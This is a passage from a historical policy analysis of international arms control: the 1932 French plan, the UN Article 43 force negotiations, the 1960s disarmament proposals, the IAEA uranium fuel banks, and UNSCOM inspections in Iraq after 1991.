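Most of the other delegations objected before they reached such details. According to Time's *Arms for Disarmament*, the Germans asked where the disarmament was in the plan and called it "a beautiful fable lacking a moral". The Italians joked that Tardieu, facing 57 armed states, wanted to create a 58th. Viscount Cecil, a British supporter of the League, thought France should first say which of its own weapons it would give up. The article said that the United States would certainly never lend its forces to a league and that the Soviet Union would see the plan as the capitalist army it had always warned about.

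Germany had grounds for its complaint, because Versailles had left it with almost none of the weapons on Tardieu's list. A rule about lending them to the League would have left France with battleships and heavy guns and Germany without. The plan was valuable to France only if it brought British and American help against a German attack, and neither country would promise that. The historian T. R. Davies (2004), in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, writes that isolationist opinion in both countries ruled out new commitments and that the British government ignored the plan. The conference took up an older draft treaty instead.

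France may not have expected anything else. T. R. Davies found that Louis Aubert, who helped to write the plan, privately called common action against aggressors "unreal" and the proposal real only "as a tactic" for winning over public opinion. France does not seem to have been merely obstructing the talks, however. Davies argues that it conceded more during the conference than any other great power, and it returned with a revised plan in November 1932. Even so, if France knew that other states would refuse the proposal, it risked little by bluffing.

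The revised plan had support from smaller countries. The minutes of the *Thirty-First Meeting* (1933) record that Nikolaos Politis of Greece accepted the whole plan on 6 February, but was ready to carry it out only as far as the principal powers would. Hitler had become German chancellor a week earlier. Germany left the conference for good in October, and the talks collapsed the following year.

On paper, the French plan reached step 5 on the sovereignty scale, because the League's police could have occupied an area without the consent of the state that governed it. The commitment was weaker for a great power, because many conditions had to be met before troops could be sent. Davies's scheme belongs at step 5 without qualification, because he wanted states to give up both the right and the means to resist.

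### Troops on call for the Security Council

The drafters of the UN Charter tried to avoid the League's dependence on volunteers. Under Article 43, members were to make special agreements promising troops and rights of passage to the Security Council. These agreements would also set the numbers, types, readiness and location of the forces. In February 1946 the Council told its Military Staff Committee to study how this would work.

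The committee reported on 30 April 1947 with 41 draft articles, and its members had agreed on 25 of them. The text appears in the United Nations' *Article 43*, an official record of how the organisation has applied the Charter. The forces would be national units drawn from each country's best, and the five permanent members would supply most of them at first. Each country would command its own troops until the Council called for them. The committee would then direct their strategy, but national officers would still lead each contingent and could communicate directly with their own governments.

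The committee had not settled the total size of the force. When the Council asked for estimates in June, the United States, Britain and France supplied them and the Soviet Union refused. The Harvard Crimson, in *House Passes Legislation Enabling Hawaii to...*, reported the Soviet argument that the Council should agree on principles before it counted men and ships. The Soviet Union supplied its figures in July.

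| Proposed by | Army divisions | Bombers | Fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 1,250 | 2,250 |
| France | 16 | 775 | 300 |
| Britain, with China agreeing | 8 to 12 | 600 | 400 |
| Soviet Union | 12 | 600 | 300 |

The American proposal came to about 280,000 soldiers in the ground divisions alone, at roughly 14,000 men to a division. The Americans also wanted three battleships, six aircraft carriers, 15 cruisers, 84 destroyers and 90 submarines, while the Soviet Union proposed no battleships or carriers. Except for the American air and naval figures, these estimates were close enough for a compromise. The harder disputes were about where the forces would come from and where they would stay.

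The Soviet Union wanted the five powers to contribute forces equal in size and composition. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions, so that one country could send mostly ships and another mostly infantry. Under strict equality, the weakest power in each branch would have set the limit for everyone. If the five had shared the American total of 1,250 bombers equally, China would have had to supply 250, which it could not have done. The Soviet draft allowed exceptions, but only by a decision of the Council, where Moscow had a veto. The draft would therefore have kept the American navy and air force from dominating the UN's forces, whereas the majority's text would have made that likely.

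They split over bases for a similar reason. The Soviet Union wanted each contingent to stay within its own country's borders until the Council needed it, apart from troops occupying former enemy states. The United States, Britain and China would have let a member keep its contingent anywhere it had a legal right to be. The United States and Britain had bases around the world, so this would have put their UN contingents close to possible trouble, and close to the Soviet Union. The Soviet rule would have left an American division an ocean away from almost any war, and made the delay before any action much longer.

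Each side wrote its text on withdrawal with the other's veto in mind. The Soviet Union wanted troops to go home within 30 to 90 days after finishing their task unless the Council decided otherwise, so a Soviet veto of any extension could have sent Western troops home on schedule. The majority wanted troops to leave as soon as possible, at a time fixed by the Council, which meant a Western veto could have prevented the Council from setting a date.

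France and China wanted the right to take their forces back for self-defence or in a national emergency, much as France had wanted in 1932. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union rejected this. Britain and France wanted separate commanders-in-chief for the land, sea and air forces, but the United States, the Soviet Union and China did not.

The Council provisionally adopted the agreed articles, then stalled on the article on equal contributions. It last discussed the report on 15 July 1947. A year later the committee's chairman, the Soviet general Vasiliev (1948), told the Council in his *Letter dated 2 July 1948* that the committee could make no more progress until the Council settled the principles. The Council never did, and no country has ever signed an agreement under Article 43.

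Geib's *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping* traces a much longer quarrel over UN forces partly to the committee's debate. It seems at least as likely that the quarrel caused the debate. A power that expected to work with the others would have cared little whether foreign troops left after 90 days or slightly later.

Even if every Article 43 agreement had been concluded, the resulting force could not have been used against a great power, because the five permanent members kept their vetoes and would have supplied most of the troops. Smaller members would have been at step 5 on the sovereignty scale. The permanent members would have faced no threat of coercion and would have had to lend troops only for operations they approved.

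The UN Security Council came closest to using an army in June 1950, after North Korea invaded South Korea. The Soviet delegate was boycotting the meetings, so he could not cast a veto. With no UN force to send, the Council recommended that members help South Korea and asked the United States to appoint the commander. In November the General Assembly recommended that every member keep some units trained and ready for UN service. No member could veto this recommendation, but it did not oblige anyone to send troops.

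### A UN army for a disarmed world

The next American proposal dealt with the strength of the great powers by disarming them. In September 1961 President Kennedy's administration published *Freedom from War*, a programme for general disarmament in three stages, and submitted a fuller treaty outline in Geneva in April 1962. States would eventually keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order. They would also supply men for a UN Peace Force, which would grow as they disarmed until no state could challenge it.

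Under the 1962 outline, the United States and the Soviet Union would have become weaker than the Peace Force only at the very end. The outline called for cutting major weapons by 30% in the first three years and by half of the remainder in the next three, which would have left each country with 35% of its original weapons after six years. The Peace Force was to start work at the beginning of the second three-year stage, when each country would still have had 70%. For most of the process, then, if one country had stopped disarming, the only possible response would have been for the other to stop too.

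The outline left difficult questions about the force's mission, size, command, bases and weapons to a later agreement. It also proposed re-examining Article 43. In a joint statement of principles in September 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union had said that the force should have "agreed types of armaments", which left open whether it would have nuclear weapons.

The Soviet draft treaty of March 1962 would have relied on national police units that stayed in their own countries until the Security Council called for them. Representatives of the communist, Western and neutral states would have commanded the units jointly and had to agree on every decision, which would have given each group a veto in addition to the veto in the Council. This would have protected the Soviet Union against a force with a Western majority, but also any violator that one of the three groups supported.

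Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, had already answered most of the questions that the American government postponed. Their book *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) rewrote the whole UN Charter. They proposed abolishing national armed forces and the veto, and giving the UN its own taxes, courts and a General Assembly with votes weighted by population. The 1960 edition proposed a UN army of 200,000 to 600,000 professional soldiers and up to 1.2 million reservists.

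Several of their rules guarded against a takeover of this army. Its soldiers would join as individuals, so no government could call a national contingent home. No country could supply more than 3% of them, or 18,000 of 600,000. Officers from smaller countries would direct the army, and it could have no bases on the territory of the largest countries.

Clark and Sohn would also have given the world body nuclear weapons, a step the American government had not committed itself to. A separate UN nuclear authority would have held them in reserve and could have released them to the army only after the UN had declared that someone had used nuclear weapons or was about to. A country caught building its first bombs would not have met this condition, so the army would have had to stop it with conventional weapons. Admiral Leahy's treaty of 1946 had a similar gap.

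Both schemes end at step 5, but Clark and Sohn's goes well beyond an enforcement body. It was in effect a limited world government, with an assembly that could legislate on armaments and an army that nobody could lawfully resist. The American plan would also have had to specify who gave the orders, and it might have created much the same thing, because a Peace Force that could overpower the United States would have governed it in at least one respect.

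### What the force would threaten

In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied threats and bargaining, considered how an international military authority would deal with industrial countries that had given up their nuclear weapons. He did not expect to find an ideal strategy. He noted that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had trouble finding strategies for themselves, and that an international command would have the same problems.

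If the United States announced in a disarmed world that it was building bombs again, a UN command with nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy American cities. This would be a terrible punishment for a country that had not yet attacked anyone, and officers from dozens of countries would have to be willing to inflict it. In 1946, John Hancock doubted that Americans would launch an atomic attack on another country over a broken agreement. There is little reason to expect more resolve from an international council, some of whose members would depend on American trade or have relatives in the target cities. In terms of the first condition for deterrence, *L* is enormous but *p* is close to zero.

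The force could instead try to stop the violation physically, by seizing the bomb plants or occupying the capital. This threat would be more proportionate and therefore more believable. But the United States had about 180 million people in 1960. If Clark and Sohn's entire army had landed there at its maximum size, including every reservist and leaving nobody for the rest of the world, it would have had one soldier for every hundred inhabitants. The Americans could have turned the world's largest industrial economy to making weapons during the fighting. A quick raid on a few plants would have been more likely to succeed, provided that the inspectors had found every plant.

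Blockades and trade embargoes carry less risk, but they work slowly, and a country that needs a year to build a bomb might well hold out for a year. All these threats look stronger against a small country. A modest force could have overpowered many UN members in 1960, and a few thousand soldiers might have been enough just to get inspectors into a site that was closed to them, as some later proposed doing in Iraq.

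A unit stationed next to an American bomb plant could occupy it within hours, but it would be surrounded by the country it was supposed to restrain, which could cut off its supplies, take its soldiers hostage or seize its weapons. If the unit had nuclear arms, seizing them would be the country's fastest way to break out. Clark and Sohn's rule against bases in the largest countries removes this danger but lengthens the action delay. Bases on islands or in small states would still need fuel, spare parts and new aircraft from the industrial countries. Missile submarines, which the US Navy had begun sending on patrol in 1960, would have been much harder to seize, but they can only bomb a country, not occupy a factory.

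### Who could seize or paralyse it

If everyone else had disarmed, whoever controlled the UN's army would have no military rival. Governments would therefore want safeguards against its misuse, and most safeguards would slow the army down. Schelling left open which civilian authority would control the force, but he mentioned that distrustful politicians might appoint several generals to command on alternate days, as he said the Roman senate did when Hannibal invaded. The joint command in the Soviet draft was a modern version of this arrangement. It would have made it very hard for one bloc to use the force against another, but nearly as hard for anyone to use the force in time.

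Planning would suffer too. Schelling pointed out that NATO could not openly acknowledge certain contingencies or prepare for them, because they were too politically sensitive. The problem would be much worse for a UN staff, whose most important task would be to prepare for war against the United States or the Soviet Union, with American and Soviet officers presumably reading the plans. The staff would have to improvise in such a war if it avoided the subject, but if it planned properly, every large member would learn exactly how the force meant to attack it and could prepare.

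Soldiers in an international force might refuse to fight their own countries. An American pilot in UN service could hardly be expected to bomb Detroit, and colleagues from allied countries might hesitate too. Schelling referred readers to an article by Henry Dicks on national loyalty and the international soldier. Clark and Sohn's 3% limit on each nationality would have kept any one of them from disabling the force, but a bloc of twenty friendly countries could still have supplied up to 60% of its members. Specialists also matter more than their numbers suggest. Few countries in 1960 could train bomber crews or maintain missiles, so the most modern units would have needed people from the same states they might have to fight.

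### Rearmament as a deterrent

Schelling had offered an alternative the year before in his *Foreign Affairs* article "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament". He argued that people would still know how to build weapons after disarmament, and that a war that began with rifles could become nuclear if it lasted long enough. Total disarmament would therefore depend on mutual deterrence, just as an armed peace does. Each country would hesitate to rearm because the others would rearm in reply.

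This resembles the strategic balance of 1946, but it doesn't require international plants that countries could seize, because each country responds with its own industry. This response is also more credible than a nuclear attack by the UN, because a government that sees its rival building bombs has an obvious interest in building its own.

Whether the threat deters depends on how much a head start is worth. Suppose two disarmed countries each need a year to make a first bomb and can then make two a month. One starts secretly, and the other discovers this and starts three months after it. When the second country finishes its first bomb, the first has seven. If the second country has only three bomb plants, the first could have destroyed them all before they produced anything. If it has twenty, at least thirteen would survive even if each of the seven bombs destroyed a plant, and the violator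 would have started a nuclear war without being able to prevent retaliation.

The number and spread of factories can matter more than how long it takes to rearm. Schelling concluded that a disarmed world might be safer if countries kept a dispersed capacity to rearm that an attacker could not easily destroy. Inspectors would prefer fewer plants, which are easier to watch. Dismantling factories would give countries more warning of rearmament, but it could also leave each country with only a few factories for an attacker to destroy and make a small lead in rearming decisive.

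A decisive lead would be dangerous even if nobody planned to cheat. Each government would know that the other might start first, and a false report of secret work could persuade either one to begin rearming as a precaution. The other would then see real preparations and respond. Good inspection helps by reassuring countries that their rivals are still disarmed, which may be as useful as catching a violator.

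States give up much less sovereignty under rearmament than under a UN army. They would have to accept inspectors, at step 3 if the inspections were to be reliable, but they would still decide for themselves whether to respond. However, the protection is very unequal. The United States and the Soviet Union could each have rearmed in response to the other, while a country without much industry would have needed one of them to act on its behalf. Rearming also only restores the balance, so Iklé's objection to restoration applies here as it did to the 1946 plan.

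## Nuclear material held by the International Atomic Energy Agency

In a speech to the UN in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material from their own stocks to a new international agency. The agency would guard this "bank" and allocate the material to peaceful uses in medicine, agriculture and electric power. The speech led to the creation of the IAEA in 1957. The agency now owns a uranium bank in Kazakhstan, but it opened only in 2019 and has a much narrower purpose than the one Eisenhower proposed.

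### Eisenhower's bank

Eisenhower wanted to shrink the arsenals as well as spread the benefits of atomic energy, and material held by the agency could not be used in bombs. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* describes the aim as bringing American and Soviet stocks below the level either country would need to launch a knock-out blow. Eisenhower thought the powers could begin without the mutual suspicion that any worldwide inspection scheme would cause. The agency would only have to check the material it received.

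The proposal did not limit how much new material each country could make, so the bank would reduce the arsenals only if countries contributed material faster than they produced it. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235 and offered to match what others gave. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. The IAEA now counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, so the Soviet pledge was enough for two bombs at most. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700.

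Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's Statute, calls the bank a technical fix that could not replace a political decision to disarm. The Soviet Union in particular had no reason to give up a large share of a stock that was still scarce.

The Statute of the IAEA, which governments approved in 1956, left these contributions voluntary. Each member could decide how much to offer and keep the material in its own stores until the agency asked for it. If the agency stored fissile material itself, it had to protect the material against forcible seizure and avoid concentrating large amounts in any one country or region. This rule was a weaker version of the strategic balance of 1946, but the agency never received enough material for it to matter.

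### The right to demand surplus plutonium

Article XII.A.5 of the Statute gives the agency a stronger power. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, which a country can separate chemically by reprocessing the fuel. The agency can approve the method of reprocessing and require that the recovered plutonium be used only for peaceful purposes, in research or in reactors that the country names. It can also require the country to deposit with it any plutonium beyond those needs, "in order to prevent stockpiling".

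Suppose a country separates 500 kg of plutonium a year and its reactors use 300 kg. Ordinary inspectors would count the remaining 200 kg and leave it where it was. The IAEA assumes 8 kg of plutonium per weapon, so after one year the country would have enough surplus for 25 bombs and could use it whenever it chose. If the agency held the surplus in another country, the owner would have to ask for it back to build bombs, or start again with what was left in its own plants.

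This would have been deterrence by denial, but the article has large gaps. The agency must return a deposit promptly when the owner requests it for a permitted use, and the owner names the reactor. In the example, the country would also keep the 300 kg it was about to use. The article covers material recovered or produced as a by-product, so it does not obviously cover uranium a country has enriched on purpose, such as the stock Iran had built up by 2025.

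The power also covers only projects the agency assists and arrangements whose parties have asked it to apply safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection. For two decades, the power had little to apply to. According to the IAEA's *International Plutonium Management* (1977), only a few countries had reprocessed fuel until shortly before then, and none of their plants had been under safeguards.

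By then more countries wanted to reprocess, and the agency's staff expected a growing surplus of separated plutonium for the rest of the century. The article pointed out that existing safeguards required meticulous accounts but did nothing to stop a country from stockpiling plutonium, which it could quickly make into a nuclear explosive. The staff tentatively concluded that it might be time to use Article XII.A.5. They recommended that reprocessing countries, suppliers and customers together design a system that treated all countries alike and regulated the release of plutonium for export and domestic use.

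### The talks on plutonium storage

In December 1978 the director general convened a group of experts to design a system for international plutonium storage. According to de Montmollin (1983), in *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*, they spent three years on a single scheme. Early in 1982 several developing countries proposed a less restrictive scheme, and three other countries responded with one more restrictive than the original. The experts sent all three schemes to the Board of Governors without recommending any. In *International Plutonium Storage*, Turrentine (1983), an American arms control official, complained that some participants had broken with the group.

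Even the original scheme might not have moved much plutonium out of its owners' reach. In March 1982 a British minister told Parliament that the proposals extended existing safeguards, and that the government did not envisage storing plutonium in Britain except what came from reprocessing there (Hansard, 1982). If other reprocessing countries had taken the same view, most of the plutonium would have stayed in the countries that had the plants and the skills to use it. International custody would still have made a seizure obvious, as under the 1946 plan for atomic plants.

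A second set of talks, on guarantees of nuclear supply, began in 1980 and did no better. A 1978 US law had in effect required the United States to renegotiate almost all its nuclear cooperation agreements, so customers had to accept new conditions for fuel and equipment they had already arranged to buy. In the talks, the main suppliers wanted strict export controls, while many importers wanted as few as possible. Fischer writes that the committee holding the talks achieved little and that international plutonium storage proved impossible to set up.

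At the end of 1995, countries without nuclear weapons had about 11 tonnes of separated plutonium under safeguards, roughly enough for 1,300 warheads. The countries held this plutonium themselves, while IAEA inspectors kept accounts of it.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The idea of an international stock came back in 2003, this time to discourage countries from enriching uranium. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, made by raising the share of uranium-235 from under 1% to between 2% and 5%. With small changes, a plant that makes this fuel can also make highly enriched uranium for bombs. A country that wants such a plant can say it needs one because foreign suppliers might cut off its fuel for political reasons. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, called for arrangements to guarantee fuel supplies and limit the number of new plants, and about a dozen proposals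 followed.

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a nuclear fuel bank run by the IAEA, on condition that others gave $100 million. The United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The pledges passed the target by May 2009, and the IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010 (Rauf, 2015).

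Opening it took another nine years. Kazakhstan had offered to be the host, and the agency negotiated with it for almost three and a half years before the two sides signed a ten-year agreement in August 2015. The agency also had to arrange transit through Russia and China, build a storage facility, and make the largest purchase in its history. Jawerth reports in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that the French company Orano delivered 32 cylinders in October 2019 and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom delivered 28 in December. The cylinders hold a total of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The donors' $150 million is meant to cover set-up and running costs until 2036.

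The uranium belongs to the IAEA and is under its jurisdiction and control, but it is stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The agency rents the storehouse for one euro a year. Plant staff may enter without the agency's permission only in an emergency. Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and security, and its laws govern the bank, according to NS Energy. This arrangement is step 4 on the sovereignty scale, international ownership on national soil, but it covers only a single storehouse that Kazakhstan volunteered to host.

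Kazakhstan could physically seize the uranium, since its own people guard it. With Rauf's illustrative mix of enrichment levels, the store would hold nearly 4 tonnes of uranium-235, enough in principle for over a hundred bombs. But turning low-enriched uranium into bomb material requires an enrichment plant, and Kazakhstan is not among the countries Rauf lists as having one. The same cylinders would be much more dangerous in a country with its own enrichment centrifuges.

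### Who may draw on the bank

A country can buy from the bank only if all of the following hold:

- a nuclear power plant has lost its supply of low-enriched uranium, and the country cannot get more from the market, another government or any other source;
- the country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA inspection;
- the agency's latest annual findings show no diversion of declared material, and the Board of Governors has no safeguards issue about the country before it;
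- the country has signed a supply agreement and paid the full cost of replacing the uranium.

The buyer must use the uranium as fuel in the plant that lost its supply. It needs the agency's consent to enrich the uranium further or pass it on, and may not use it for any military purpose. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any national export controls, but Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality* (2011), sees them as only very basic standards. Both have a point, because the limits on using the uranium are tight but most countries have already accepted nearly all the conditions for getting it. The buyer does not have to give up enrichment or have an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

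The director general decides whether a country meets the conditions, without a board vote on each request. This was meant to reassure buyers that no supplier could block them for political reasons. The board still has some influence, because a country is ineligible while the board is considering a safeguards issue about it. Harvey notes that a majority of the board's 35 members could dismiss a spurious accusation. Iran, which the board found in non-compliance in 2025, could not use the bank. The same rule would exclude most countries whose enrichment worried their neighbours.

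Some supplier governments also wanted the right to approve each sale of uranium they had supplied. Rauf, who worked at the agency for much of this dispute, argued that this would defeat the bank's purpose, because the governments that had cut off a country's supply could then stop the bank from helping it.

No country appears to have drawn on the bank. A spokeswoman for the Ulba plant said nobody had requested the uranium since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. She spoke before 2026, but a later request would probably have made news.

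### The Russian reserve at Angarsk

Russia set up a similar reserve at Angarsk in Siberia much more quickly, mainly because it already had the uranium, the site and the money.

| | Bank in Kazakhstan | Reserve at Angarsk |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes |
| Owner before a sale | IAEA | Russia |
| Who paid | Donors, who pledged $150 million in all | Russia, for a stock worth about $250 million |
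| Board approval | December 2010 | November 2009 |
| Fully stocked | December 2019 | December 2010 |
| Who decides on a request | IAEA director general | IAEA director general |
| Price | Full cost of replacement | Market price |
| Way out | Through Russia or China | Through Russia |

If the director general approves a request, Russia transfers the uranium to the IAEA, which supplies it to the buyer. According to IAEA figures from 2010, Russia also pays for storage, security and safeguards, and uses the proceeds of any sale to refill the reserve. Russia has agreed in advance to release the uranium, so on paper it has no say in individual cases. But Russia holds the cylinders, and if it refused to hand them over, the agency could complain to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

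Ownership by the IAEA removes that problem in Kazakhstan, but it does not remove the dependence on Russia for transit. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the French cylinders travelled by ship to Russia and then by train, which took more than four weeks. In 2015 Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, agreed to let the agency's uranium through without interference. The agency also has a transit agreement with China, which would matter to any buyer in a dispute with Russia.

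### What three reloads can do

The 90 tonnes in Kazakhstan are enough to fill the core of one typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, or to refuel it three times. Such a reactor usually replaces about a third of its fuel every 12 to 18 months, so the bank could keep one running for roughly three to four and a half years. That should give a country with a single reactor enough time to find another supplier. A country with twenty reactors that each refuelled once a year would empty the bank in less than two months.

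Rauf puts the world market at more than 380 reloads a year, so the bank holds less than three days' supply for the world. At the same ratio, Angarsk would provide four reloads. Harvey credits it with two full cores, which would be six reloads, still less than six days' supply. Either reserve could help a small customer through a political dispute but is too small to replace a major supplier.

Even the small customer would need more help, because the cylinders contain uranium hexafluoride, which cannot go straight into a reactor. A factory must first convert it to another chemical form and shape it into fuel for the customer's type of reactor. If the government that cut off the uranium also controlled the only suitable factory, the bank's uranium would be of little use. Japan suggested in 2006 that countries register their spare capacity at every stage up to finished fuel, so the agency could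 match it with customers in need. Harvey thought such a register could still be added to the existing arrangements.

The bank is therefore a supply reserve and a poor instrument of punishment. If the IAEA suspects a country and refuses to sell to it, the country loses almost nothing as long as commercial suppliers are willing to sell, so *L* is close to zero in the first condition for deterrence. If the suppliers also refuse, their refusal causes the loss, and they could have refused without the bank. The Statute allows the agency to call for the return of material after a violation, but the agency has no means of collecting cylinders from a government that keeps them.

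In 1946 the American consultants wanted an authority that owned all the world's useful uranium deposits, so a country it cut off would have had nowhere else to buy. Some later proposals moved back toward this. Austria suggested in 2007 that all transactions in nuclear fuel eventually go through an international bank. In 2008 Germany proposed that a country cede territory to the IAEA for an enrichment plant, with the agency deciding who could buy from it. Neither went ahead. Harvey found that the schemes the board approved had to leave the existing market alone, so they could never give the agency much power over any country's supply. How well AI chips work as a reward for states would also depend on where else those states could get them.

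### The objection that fuel banks deny technology

Many developing countries thought even these modest reserves were a first step towards taking away their right to enrich uranium. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. At the treaty's 2010 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, which represented more than 100 countries, rejected attempts to discourage some peaceful activities because of their "alleged 'sensitivity'". The IAEA's board usually works by consensus, but eight of its 35 members had already voted against the Angarsk reserve and three had abstained, according to a diplomat cited in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*.

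These countries had some reason to be suspicious. Once supply was guaranteed, it would be easy to argue that nobody needed a new enrichment plant, and the countries that already had plants would remain the sellers. The American law of 1978 had also shown that a supplier could change its terms after customers had come to depend on it.

Glyn Davies, the American ambassador to the IAEA, replied that the bank would "protect the rights of all states to the peaceful use of nuclear energy", according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA agrees on establishment of int’l nuclear fuel bank* (2010). The rules support him, since even a country with its own enrichment plant may use the bank. The board and the member states also stressed that the bank added to countries' rights under the treaty and would not limit their choices. Harvey argues that the sponsors had their own reasons to keep the conditions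 light, because strict ones would have driven away the countries they hoped to attract. The drawback of this compromise was that countries could use the bank without promising anything about enrichment.

John Ritch, the head of the nuclear industry's trade association, doubted that anyone would need the bank. He said in World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* that nobody had explained why governments would deny fuel to a country that was keeping its commitments and then supply it through the IAEA. This objection is stronger against a reserve owned by a supplier than against one owned by the agency. The uranium in Kazakhstan is already in place and paid for by donors, so the agency would not have to ask them for it. It would still need a transit country and someone to make the fuel.

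### Whether any country has given up enrichment

There is no good evidence that a country has given up enrichment because of a fuel bank. Of the 30 countries that used nuclear power in 2015, more than half had no enrichment plant, but they were already buying fuel abroad before either reserve existed. Enrichment is expensive and technically difficult, and the market has generally supplied these countries reliably. A fuel bank might have helped reassure a government that quietly decided against building a plant, but outsiders would probably not know.

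The United Arab Emirates comes closest to being an example of a country that gave up enrichment because of the reserves. It gave $10 million to the IAEA's fuel bank and renounced enrichment in a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. But it signed that agreement in May 2009, before the IAEA's board had approved either reserve, and in return it got access to American nuclear technology.

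Iran kept enriching uranium after both reserves were approved. Its government had long argued that it could not rely on foreign fuel. The reserves weakened that argument somewhat, but their rules would have excluded Iran while the board was examining its programme. Harvey had predicted in 2011 that a country seeking enrichment for prestige or a possible weapon would remain unconstrained. The 2015 nuclear deal did more to limit Iran's stock. In return for benefits that included sanctions relief, Iran had to keep less than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride and sell or dilute the rest. Rauf suggested that Iran donate its surplus to the bank or sell it to the bank at a discount, but the bank bought its uranium from Orano and Kazatomprom.

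## Weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq had much less choice about international control in 1991 than countries have about buying from the IAEA's fuel bank. It had invaded Kuwait the year before, a coalition led by the United States had driven it out, and the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors worked in Iraq for the next twelve years, except for a gap of almost four years, and had a legal right to enter any site. The inspections and accompanying sanctions largely disarmed the country. The United States and Britain still invaded in 2003, to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

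### The terms of the ceasefire

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 km, and the plants that made them, all under international supervision. Iraq also had to hand over any material usable in nuclear weapons to the IAEA for removal. The Council left the nuclear work to the IAEA and created a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), for everything else.

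Iraq had fifteen days to declare what weapons it had, but UNSCOM could also inspect sites that Iraq had not declared. Other countries could not buy Iraqi oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, so any permanent member could keep the ban in place by using its veto. The Council seems to have expected a short job, since it allowed 45 days to draw up a plan and another 45 to carry it out, with long-term monitoring to follow.

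In May, Iraq accepted a detailed set of rights for the inspectors in an exchange of letters with the UN. They could travel freely, interview people, keep documents, take samples, install equipment and survey the country from the air. Iraq could send an observer to interviews and flights, but it had no right to turn anyone away. This is step 3 on the sovereignty scale, inspection that cannot be refused, although Iraq consented only because it had lost a war. The Council added to the rules several times.

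| Resolution | What the Council demanded or created |
|---|---|
| 687 (April 1991) | Disarmament, inspection of any site, and sanctions until the Council was satisfied |
| 707 (August 1991) | Full disclosure of all weapons programmes, and wider rights for inspectors, including the use of their own helicopters |
| 715 (October 1991) | Long-term monitoring |
| 1284 (December 1999) | A new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, and a route to suspending sanctions |
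| 1441 (November 2002) | A last chance to comply, access to every site including presidential palaces, and a warning of serious consequences |

### Small staffs and borrowed equipment

Stephen Black, who worked at UNSCOM's headquarters, described the organisation in the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002), a collection of papers by former inspectors and other specialists. UNSCOM had about 50 people in New York and another 50 in Bahrain and Baghdad, under an executive chairman and a panel of 21 arms control experts. The IAEA's Action Team for Iraq had about a dozen people. UNSCOM's budget was only about $30 million a year, because governments lent it most of its inspectors and equipment for free.

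UNSCOM sent more than 250 teams to Iraq between 1991 and 1998. The smallest had three inspectors and the largest more than 80. UNSCOM also kept monitors in the country continuously for five years. By October 1997 the IAEA had made about 500 site inspections.

The teams searched factories, military bases, files and computers, often with little or no notice. Between visits, video cameras monitored equipment with both civilian and military uses, and other devices sampled the air for chemicals. Helicopters carried gamma-ray detectors and ground-penetrating radar. The United States also flew a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane, over Iraq for UNSCOM. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman until 1997, said that Iraq received 24 hours' notice of where the plane would enter and leave, but that nobody asked for Iraq's approval. UNSCOM had only two people to interpret the photographs, so Israeli specialists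 helped under an arrangement with Washington.

### The stand-off over documents in 1991

In its first declaration, Iraq listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles but denied having a biological weapons programme or any nuclear work outside the IAEA's existing inspections. In late June 1991, inspectors tried to stop vehicles carrying calutrons, machines that enrich uranium using magnets, and Iraqis fired warning shots to keep them away. The Council protested, and Iraq promised immediate access in future. In early September, Iraq blocked the first team that wanted to use UNSCOM's own helicopters.

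A more serious confrontation followed in late September, when the IAEA's inspectors found the records of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The UN's chronology gives the sequence:

1. Iraqi officials confiscated some of the documents.
2. The inspectors refused to surrender a second set.
3. Iraq would not let the team leave with them, so the inspectors stayed in the site's car park for four days.
4. The president of the Security Council threatened enforcement action by its members.
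5. Iraq let the team leave with the documents.

During the stand-off, Iraq also sent a letter that the Council took as unconditional acceptance of Resolution 707, including the helicopter flights.

The threat was believable because the coalition had just defeated Iraq and the Council was united. That summer, a force capable of invading still surrounded the country, according to Charles Duelfer, an American who later became deputy chairman of UNSCOM. He described Iraq's calculations in his 2004 report as Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), the head of American intelligence. To keep its secret, Iraq would also have had to take the papers from UN inspectors by force.

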